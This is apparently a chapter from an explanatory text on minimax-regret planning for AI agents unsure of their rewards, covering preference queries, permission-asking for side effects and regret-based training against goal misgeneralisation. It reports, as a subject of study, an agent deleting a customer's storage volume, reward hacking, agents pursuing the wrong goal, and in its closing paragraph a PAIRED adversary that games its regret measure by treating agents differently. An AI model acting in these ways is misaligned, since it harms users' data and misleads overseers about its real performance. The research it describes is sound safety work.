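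They represent a policy by its occupancy measure **f**. The policy's value under a reward function **r** is then **r**·**f**, the sum of each reward times how often the agent earns it. An imaginary adversary picks a feasible **r** and a rival policy **g** to maximise the regret, **r**·**g** − **r**·**f**, and the agent picks **f** to make that maximum as small as possible.

There are infinitely many pairs of reward and rival, but only a few usually matter. Regan and Boutilier find them by *constraint generation*. The agent first finds the best policy against a short list of pairs. The adversary then looks for the pair that gives this policy the largest regret. If that regret is larger than for any pair on the list, the new pair joins the list and the agent finds a new policy. Otherwise the current policy is optimal.

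The courier example takes two rounds. If the list starts with only *w* = 8, the agent does nothing, with a regret of 0. The adversary then picks *w* = 0 and the Fast plan, which gives a regret of 10. With both values on the list, the agent mixes Careful and Fast in a ratio of 11 to 1, and the adversary can't raise the regret above 3.67.

The adversary's step takes the most computation. It requires a yes-or-no variable for every combination of state and action, so the exact method is feasible only for small problems. Regan and Boutilier also tried letting these variables take fractional values, which was much faster and gave an average error in the minimax regret of well under 10 per cent.

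*A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (Oh and Kim, 2012) cites earlier work showing that the problem is NP-hard, so no method is likely to be fast in every case. The paper speeds up the computation by considering only *nondominated* policies, those that are optimal for at least one feasible reward. The adversary's rival is always one of these, and the agent never needs any other policy in its mixture. That is why the Fast plan dropped out of the best mixture when the Bulk plan was added. Each nondominated policy is optimal in its own region of the space of rewards, so the algorithm moves between neighbouring regions until it has found every nondominated policy. The number of these policies can still be very large.

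Maximin is often easier to compute because a planner can work backwards one step at a time. Doing the same for regret would let the adversary choose a new reward at every step, which gives it too much power. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020), in *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, study agents that are unsure of both the costs and how the world works. They prove that stepwise planning is exact if the unknowns at different steps are independent. If they aren't, the planner can let the adversary change its choice only every *n* steps. A larger *n* gives a more accurate answer but takes longer to compute.

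### Asking the designer

The adversary's choice also shows which of the designer's uncertainties matter, so the agent can ask her about those. Regan and Boutilier use *bound queries*, such as "Is this reward at least 3?" Each answer removes part of the feasible set.

In the courier example, the agent might ask first whether *w* is at least 4, and then about the middle of whichever half remains.

| After two answers, *w* lies between | Best plan | Largest regret |
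|---|---|---|
| 0 and 2 | Fast | 2 |
| 2 and 4 | Careful | 0 |
| 4 and 6 | Careful | 0 |
| 6 and 8 | Nothing | 0 |

Two questions reduce the largest regret from 4 to at most 2, and to zero in three of the four cases. In those three cases, the agent knows which plan is best even though it still doesn't know *w*.

When many rewards are unknown, the simplest way for the agent to choose which one to ask about is to pick the one with the widest range of possible values. Regan and Boutilier's better method multiplies each range by how often the agent's current policy or the adversary's rival policy would earn that reward. The agent doesn't ask about a reward that neither policy would earn, because it can't affect the regret between them.

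They tested both methods on 20 randomly generated problems with 50 unknown rewards each, using a program that answered truthfully from a hidden reward function. The targeted questions reduced the largest regret to zero after fewer than 100 answers on average. The policy was already nearly optimal after 50 answers, and the remaining questions were needed only to prove it. At the end, the ranges still had 67.8 per cent of their original total width. Asking about the widest range each time reduced this to 15.6 per cent, but the policies improved more slowly.

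In a second test, the agent allocated computing resources between two servers, a problem with 900 combinations of state and action. The largest regret was close to zero after about 200 questions, which concerned 12 per cent of the combinations. When the researchers used maximin to choose both the policies and the questions, the questions covered 68 per cent of the combinations and the policies were worse. In the random problems, the regret-based method overtook maximin after the first few questions on guaranteed value, the measure that maximin optimises.

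*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) points out that a limit on regret for one set of options generally doesn't carry over to another, because the agent may have learned little about the utility itself. An agent that has just discovered the Bulk plan may have to start asking questions again. The same paper notes that regret-based questioning gives a limit on regret once the answers are in, but no advance limit on the number of questions.

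Bound queries help with harms that the designer can't list, since she only has to recognise them. But the agent can ask only about states that its model distinguishes. The designer also has to judge a state's immediate reward separately from what the state leads to, and Regan and Boutilier warn that people easily confuse the two. For example, someone who dislikes an open door may be worried that the cat will get out. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) instead uses feedback to correct a proxy reward over time, but it also concentrates on policies that could still be optimal.

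### Asking permission for side effects

Regan and Boutilier's agent may follow a harmful policy while it waits for answers. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) avoids this by forbidding side effects until the user has approved them. It describes the world by *features*, such as whether a carpet is clean or a door is open. The agent knows it may change some features, called free, and must not change others, called locked. It treats the rest, called unknown, as locked until the user says otherwise. A *safely-optimal* policy is the best policy that never changes a locked or unknown feature.

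The agent may interrupt the user once, to ask about at most *k* features. It first works out which features are relevant. A feature is relevant if the best policy would change it under some set of permissions. In one example, a robot has to reach a switch past a carpet, three boxes and some doors. The carpet, two of the boxes and one door are relevant. The robot never asks about the third box, because no good route would move it.

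The agent then uses minimax regret to choose a question instead of a policy. The regret of a question is the value the agent loses by asking it instead of the best alternative, given what the user actually permits.

Suppose a robot has three shortcuts and a permitted route worth 0. One shortcut crosses rugs 1 and 2 and is worth 10, one crosses only rug 1 and is worth 8, and one crosses rug 3 and is worth 9. The robot may ask about two rugs.

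| Question | Worst case | Value after asking | Value after the best alternative question | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rugs 1 and 2 | Only rug 3 is free | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Rugs 1 and 3 | Rugs 1 and 2 are free | 8 | 10 | 2 |
| Rugs 2 and 3 | Rugs 1 and 2 are free | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The robot should ask about rugs 1 and 3. A greedy robot would ask about rugs 1 and 2, because together they open the best shortcut. It would gain nothing if the user cared about rug 1.

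Zhang and colleagues ran 1,500 trials on a six-by-six grid with randomly placed carpets. Their algorithm found the minimax-regret question in every case where they could check it against an exhaustive search, and was much faster. A greedy method did about as well when the robot could ask about very few carpets or nearly all of them. It did worst by comparison when the robot could ask about four of ten relevant carpets.

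In this method, the ban on unapproved changes limits how bad the outcome can be, which minimax regret alone does not do. Regret only determines what the agent asks, so a badly chosen question makes the agent less useful but no less safe. The PocketOS agent would have had to ask before deleting the storage volume if its model had a feature for the customers' data. The agent could still harm something its model leaves out, such as the fish in a pond whose connection to the drain nobody included.

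The method also assumes that the agent starts with at least one safe policy. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, a follow-up by the same team, drops this assumption. The robot may find that every route to the switch disturbs something. It then tries to find a safe route, or prove that none exists, with as few questions as possible on average.

### Preparing a few policies in advance

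Sometimes the uncertainty is resolved just before the agent starts work, too late to design a new policy. For example, a hospital may have to validate a treatment protocol, or a rescue team may have to train for a plan, long before anyone knows the details of the case. In *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*, Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026) look for the best set of *k* policies to prepare when someone can pick the most suitable one after the uncertainty is resolved. The uncertainty may be about the rewards, how the world works, or both.

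If the courier's principal will learn *w* on the morning of the delivery, preparing only the Careful plan gives a largest regret of 4. Preparing Careful and Fast reduces it to 2, and preparing all three plans reduces it to zero.

Lutz and colleagues found the same pattern of early gains in six kinds of test problem, including machine maintenance and disaster rescue. Going from one policy to two always reduced regret the most, and in two of the problems it eliminated regret. Finding the best set of policies is NP-hard even when *k* is 1. Their algorithm searches over ways to group the possible worlds and over policies for each group, and it discards any branch that can't beat the best solution found so far. With one policy and a five-minute limit, it matched or beat five other methods on 11 of 13 problems and came within 0.01 of the best on the other two. It proved its answer optimal on nine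 problems, while the only other method that can prove optimality did so on three.

The uncertainty must be resolved before the agent acts, which is a problem for unlisted harms. A designer may well learn in time that a street has a school on it, but she is less likely to do so for a harm that shows up only after the delivery.

### Regret over environments in training

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) applies the rule to a different unknown. The designer trusts her reward but doesn't know what preferences training will give the agent. In *goal misgeneralisation*, an agent stays capable in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. For example, a mouse trained to find cheese in mazes where the cheese is nearly always in the top left corner may learn to go to the corner instead of to the cheese, and its behaviour in training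 would be almost the same either way.

Regret in this work is the gap between the mouse's score in a maze and the best possible score in that maze. It ranges over environments, here the mazes, rather than over a set of utilities, and the reward is the same throughout. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that this reward is reliable even in the rare mazes that separate the two goals, and acknowledge that real rewards may fail in just such cases. The robot that met lava had a reward that failed in this way, and training it to have low regret everywhere would only have made it pursue that faulty reward more consistently. The method brings what the agent learns into line with the reward, but does not bring the reward closer to the principal's true utility.

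The first theorem concerns ordinary training, which maximises the average score over a fixed mixture of mazes. Scores lie between 0 and 1, and training stops within ε of the best average. If revealing mazes make up at most a share ε of the mixture, some policy that pursues the wrong goal passes training, though training may not produce that policy. Suppose ε is 0.01 and 1 per cent of training mazes have the cheese away from the corner. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average, so training may accept it. If 90 per cent of the mazes it meets later are revealing, and ignoring the cheese lowers its score by more than 0.8 in each, it loses more than 0.72 on average.

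By the second theorem, if a policy's largest expected regret is within ε of the minimum, the policy scores within ε of the best possible on every mixture of the mazes considered. This is because the mouse sees the whole maze, so one policy can in principle be optimal in all of them, and the minimum is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε in every maze, and therefore on every mixture. The converse also holds, so only such policies are safe against every possible change in the mixture.

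The guarantee weakens if the agent can't see which environment it is in. Two environments may require opposite actions, so that no policy has zero regret in both. The agent then has no incentive to reduce its regret in an easy environment below the unavoidable regret in the hardest one. The courier has this problem because it can't observe *w*.

### Mazes, keys and collusion

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea on three maze tasks. In the first, the cheese was usually in the corner. In the second, it was usually on a dish, and the wrong goal was to reach the dish. In the third, the mouse collected keys to open chests. Keys were usually scarce in training, so a mouse could learn to value the keys themselves and waste time collecting more than it needed. The researchers varied the share of revealing training mazes from 0.001 to 10 per cent, then tested the agents on mazes that were mostly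 revealing.

With ordinary training, about 10 per cent of the mazes had to be revealing for the agents to learn the right goal in the corner and key tasks, and about 1 per cent in the dish task. In regret-based training, an adversary kept a stock of mazes in which the agent's regret seemed highest, and trained the agent on those. In the corner task, every version of this method succeeded when 1 per cent of mazes were revealing. The strongest version could also make altered copies of the mazes in stock, and it calculated regret exactly by solving each maze. It performed well in all three tasks even when only one maze in 100,000 was revealing.

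When revealing mazes were very rare in the dish task, 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training did not match what most regret-based methods achieved in 200 million. But the adversary needs some way to reach such mazes. When the supply of training mazes contained none, the adversary succeeded only if its alterations could move the cheese.

Maximin training failed badly, and its agents did poorly even in ordinary mazes. Its adversary selects mazes with low scores, and scores are lowest in mazes where walls cut the mouse off from the cheese. In the corner task, these unsolvable mazes usually made up about 80 per cent of the adversary's stock, compared with 18 per cent of the ordinary supply. An adversary that maximises regret does not favour unsolvable mazes, because the best possible score in them is zero, the same as the agent's score, so the regret is zero.

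Outside a simple maze, nobody can calculate the best possible score. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) explains that exact regret requires the optimal policy, so practical methods rely on estimates. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried an estimate, the agent's highest score so far in a maze minus its current average. With this estimate, the strongest adversary did worse than ordinary training in the key task. The estimate is low for mazes where the agent has never done well, so the adversary passed over the mazes that the agent most needed. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, find that existing estimates fail to identify difficult environments, and that the problem is worse in larger environments. Their own estimate did better in their tests.

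Another approach trains a second agent and uses its score in place of the best possible score. In PAIRED, an early system of this kind, an adversary earned reward for the gap between the two agents' scores. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that the adversary was supposed to set both agents the same task, but it seemed to tell them apart and make things harder for the first agent and easier for the second. This raised the estimated regret without exposing any real weakness. The researchers never fully established how the adversary recognised the agents.
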